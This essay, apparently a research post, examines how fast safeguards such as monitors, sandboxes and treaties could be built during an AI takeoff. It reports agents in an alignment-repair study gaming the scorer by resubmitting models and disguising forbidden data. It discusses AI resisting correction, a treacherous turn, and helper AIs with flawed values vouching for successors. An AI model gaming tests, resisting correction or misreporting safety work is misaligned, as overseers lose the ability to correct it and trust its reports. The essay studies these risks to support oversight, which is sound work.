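If AI can resist correction early, the window for correcting it is about six months whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because the two cases have had little time to diverge. How soon AI learns to resist and how long the first few doublings take then matter much more than whether acceleration is self-sustaining. Given the estimates above, six months to three years seems a sensible range to plan for, though the window could be shorter.

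A month late in the takeoff would also be worth less than a month at the start, because people would have more to deal with. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

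In a treacherous turn, people might not learn that the window had closed until they tried to correct the AI.

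## How far AI labour could shorten the lead times

During a takeoff, the AI systems that speed up capability research could also work on safeguards. AI agents already audit new models and test sandboxes for weaknesses. If AI sped up capability research and safeguard work equally, a safeguard that was on schedule would still be ready in time, however short the takeoff became. But some safeguard work takes just as long no matter how much AI labour is available.

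### The lead-time formula

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to whole organisations. For a safeguard, the part that does not speed up is the serial floor. If L is the build lead time with today's labour, F the serial floor and s the speed-up on everything else, the new lead time is

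F + (L − F)/s.

If a safeguard takes 36 months to build and 12 of those are the floor, a tenfold speed-up cuts the other 24 months to 2.4 and the total to 14.4. No speed-up can bring the total below 12 months. The table shows the total for the same 36-month safeguard under different floors and speed-ups.

| Serial floor | AI works 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
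| 3 months | 19.5 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 14.4 months | 12.2 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 25.2 months | 24.1 months |

With a 12-month floor, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves only another 2.2 months. Cutting the floor to 9.8 months would save as much, and might require only a shorter notice period.

Capability research has a floor too, because training runs and chip deliveries take time. Suppose a dangerous capability is 48 months away at today's pace, and only 3 of those months cannot be shortened. The 36-month safeguard, with its 12-month floor, would then be ready a year before the capability. At a tenfold speed-up, the capability would arrive after 3 + 45/10 = 7.5 months and the safeguard after 12 + 24/10 = 14.4 months, almost seven months late. The safeguard loses its lead at a speed-up of about 2.3 times. If capability research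 also had a 12-month floor, the safeguard would be ready first at any speed-up. Safeguards that need laws, treaties or new hardware probably have higher floors than capability research, so they would fall behind even if AI sped up both equally.

### Which work speeds up

AI labour saves the most time on software, because a computer can often check the result. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software error. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Monitors, sandboxes and stop mechanisms consist largely of software, so AI could speed up much of the work of building them.

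AI labour shortens experiments less, because safety tests, like capability research, have to wait for scarce chips and for model runs to finish. It shortens the making and installing of hardware even less. Anthropic names chip fabrication and the expansion of electricity grids as possible limits on AI progress, and the same limits would apply to the new chips that some treaty verification needs.

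Adopting an improvement can take longer than inventing it. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. AI can widen the gap between finding a problem and fixing it. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and patching them became the slower step.

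Legal procedures often run on fixed schedules. Forethought mentions a US Food and Drug Administration meeting about Pfizer's Covid vaccine, held almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The delay may have been because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice. If AI worked at ten times today's pace, it would do work that now takes 150 days during a 15-day notice period.

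Trust between states may take even longer to build. Anthropic notes that verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the trust they depended on, took decades to build. AI might help with the bargaining. Forethought suggests that countries could send AI delegates that exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. That could remove some obstacles to a deal, but each government would first have to believe that the delegates had forgotten everything else.

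People also need time to think. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology with a world in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could save some of that time by preparing the options and summarising the evidence, but the people responsible would still have to understand the summary well enough to disagree with it.

### AI researchers that repair known faults

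Some of the best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from an experiment in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to repair in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

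Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate program for scoring. Each fault had three to five tests, which measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the training had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count, and the agents were not allowed to simply copy a stronger model's answers.

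For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Tests with Petri, the automatic red-teaming tool, showed improvements for almost every fault.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The average was 8.6 hours for the four faults where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

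The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. A researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for one eight-hour day.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The results are still impressive, but they show the advantage of trying many methods quickly more than they show better judgement.

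#### A weaker model repairing a stronger one

In a further test, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

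Sixty hours would be much less than the weeks that developers have sometimes needed for a repair. But the agent was trying to raise its score on this audit, so the score may overstate how well the repair works elsewhere. The study also did not test whether such repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make many of their models more capable.

#### Faults without a test

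The agents could repair these faults only because people already knew about them and had built several good tests for each. When the agents tried to improve a model on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. An unnoticed value-loading error has no tests, so AI labour may shorten the time it takes to repair errors much sooner than the time it takes to discover them.

Some faults also take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues point out that the harder ones may show only after a model has worked on its own for days, and they worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. If five agents split 150 methods equally and each tested its 30 one at a time, half-hour trials would take 15 hours and three-day trials would take 90 days, however quickly the agents could think of the next method. More chips would let them run more trials at once,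 but then they could not use the result of one trial to choose the next.

### Human review as the bottleneck

When AI produces work faster, somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code).

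By April 2026, the company's average developer was producing 2.09 times as many changes as before. Total changes had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company made up the difference mainly by handing review to AI.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
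| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size.

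The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not drop sharply. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses slower damage and that the company was unusually well suited to using AI. Its developers worked on customer-support software, where a bad change often causes a visible fault, whereas a mistake in an alignment audit might have no visible effect until the model acted on its wrong values.

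The speed-up was also gradual. A developer's output rose only about 12% when they first used AI, and doubled after roughly nine months of use. The formula's tenfold speed-up may therefore come too late for a short correction window, unless people have already learned to work with the AI systems involved.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck in its work. It now has Claude read proposed changes first, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

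Suppose that people must review the work on the 36-month safeguard, and that this takes 6 of the 24 months that AI would otherwise speed up. The floor then rises from 12 months to 18, and a tenfold speed-up reduces the lead time to 19.8 months instead of 14.4. AI reviewers could recover most of the difference, but that would mean relying on AI to check AI. The 19.8-month figure may be optimistic, since AI tends to produce more for people to review.

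#### Checking that somebody understands the work

Reviewers can also approve work they do not understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Their analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew. They fear that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for experts.

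Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without using AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, development of that piece would stop until somebody did. The auditors would check only a sample, to avoid delaying all the research.

The audit would deliberately keep some human time in the schedule, so that the people in charge would be more likely to notice a mistake and know how to repair it. It would not require them to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably. Even a team that understood its training method perfectly might not know what values the model had learned.

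### Whether people can rely on AI safety work

An AI that helps with safeguards may have the same wrong values as the model it is supposed to correct. It would then have no reason to see them as wrong. If the AI whose goal is to close as many complaints as possible examined a successor with the same goal, it might report that the successor was working very well.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI does research to show that the next is safe. Even honest and well-meaning AIs could mislead people and cause the plan to fail, because safety research is harder to check than capability research. Mistakes in capability research usually lead to a worse test score, and the researcher can try again. But a mistake in safety research may produce a reassuring result, which developers cannot safely test by releasing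 a powerful model to see whether it does harm.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes might be harder to notice than human ones. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people overlook. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model could learn that it is being tested. Many copies of one model could also produce ten studies that seem to support one another but all depend on the same false assumption, a common-cause failure.

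In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, so the result leaves open how useful the method would be in practice.

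If people can safely use only part of the speed that AI labour offers, safeguards fall further behind capabilities. Suppose AI speeds up capability research tenfold, but the need to check its work limits the speed-up on safeguards to threefold. The 36-month safeguard then takes 12 + 24/3 = 20 months, because 12 of its 36 months can't be shortened.

#### Older models, checkable tasks and monitoring

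Developers could reduce the risk by giving safety work to an older model that people have audited and used for longer. The Sonnet 5 experiment is encouraging because it shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 scored only 2 points below the early Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 4.5 points that Cunningham and colleagues associate with one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. After five doublings, an unchanged helper would be more than 22 points behind. An older model from the same developer might also share the newer one's flaws.

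Developers could also restrict AI to work whose results are easy to check. An agent that finds a way out of a sandbox can demonstrate it, so people need not trust the agent's motives. But if the agent reports that it found no way out, people have to trust that it searched properly. AI labour is therefore much more dependable for finding faults than for confirming that a system has none. Finding faults helps a great deal with sandboxes and monitors, but developers need more than a list of repaired faults to decide that a model is safe to use.

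Other AI models can watch the helper as it works. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data. The researchers excluded all the cheating attempts, only one of which ranked among the top three methods for its fault. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating, and it could have shared the agents' blind spots.

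Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make AI reliable at work that people cannot easily check, and consider both unfinished. Developers could train it on easier tasks and hope that its skill carries over, but people would have to know whether it had, which is the same problem again. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones, but current methods for combining the easier judgements do not handle shared errors well.

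### What cannot wait for better AI

People may gain little by doing a task now if AI will soon do it far more quickly. In Forethought's example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today mainly helps patients who need one before then. Some work on safeguards is similar. Today's systems need working tools for reading a monitor's alerts, but engineers don't need to perfect every tool if AI could build a better one in a day.

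Waiting for AI that could deal with a danger is a mistake when the danger comes first. Forethought gives the example of a group that uses moderately capable AI to take over a country. A later and wiser AI could not easily undo the takeover, because the group would control that AI. Forethought also argues that people can reform slow institutions only if they start before an intelligence explosion. It suggests, among other things, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, since officials can't benefit from the AI's speed if they aren't allowed to use it.

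Windows on Theory argues that AI is unlikely to become an expert safety researcher before it is in wide use, because companies will probably have put capable agents into important jobs by then. It also argues that new discoveries will be useless without systems for putting them into practice. For example, AI that finds software flaws helps much more if computers can already receive and verify updates over the internet. The essay therefore recommends spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety throughout, instead of planning to concentrate on it later.

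People can use the lead-time formula to choose what to do first. Suppose they have 12 months before AI makes everything except the floor ten times faster. If they spend those months on ordinary work for the 36-month safeguard, they still have 12 months of ordinary work and the whole 12-month floor left, which together take another 13.2 months with AI. If they finish the floor first, AI can do the remaining 24 months of work in 2.4 months.

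They cannot always choose that order, because a factory cannot make a chip that nobody has designed. But they can do just enough of the early work to start the slow part. A government can begin training inspectors before it has settled every rule they will apply, and it can pass a law that leaves the technical standards for later. Developers can keep full records of how their models behave. Later AI could search those records for signs of a fault, but could not recreate them if nobody had kept them.

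The first AI systems that people rely on for safety research also need auditing before they take over the work. A later, more capable AI could audit them better, but the earlier systems might have helped to build it.
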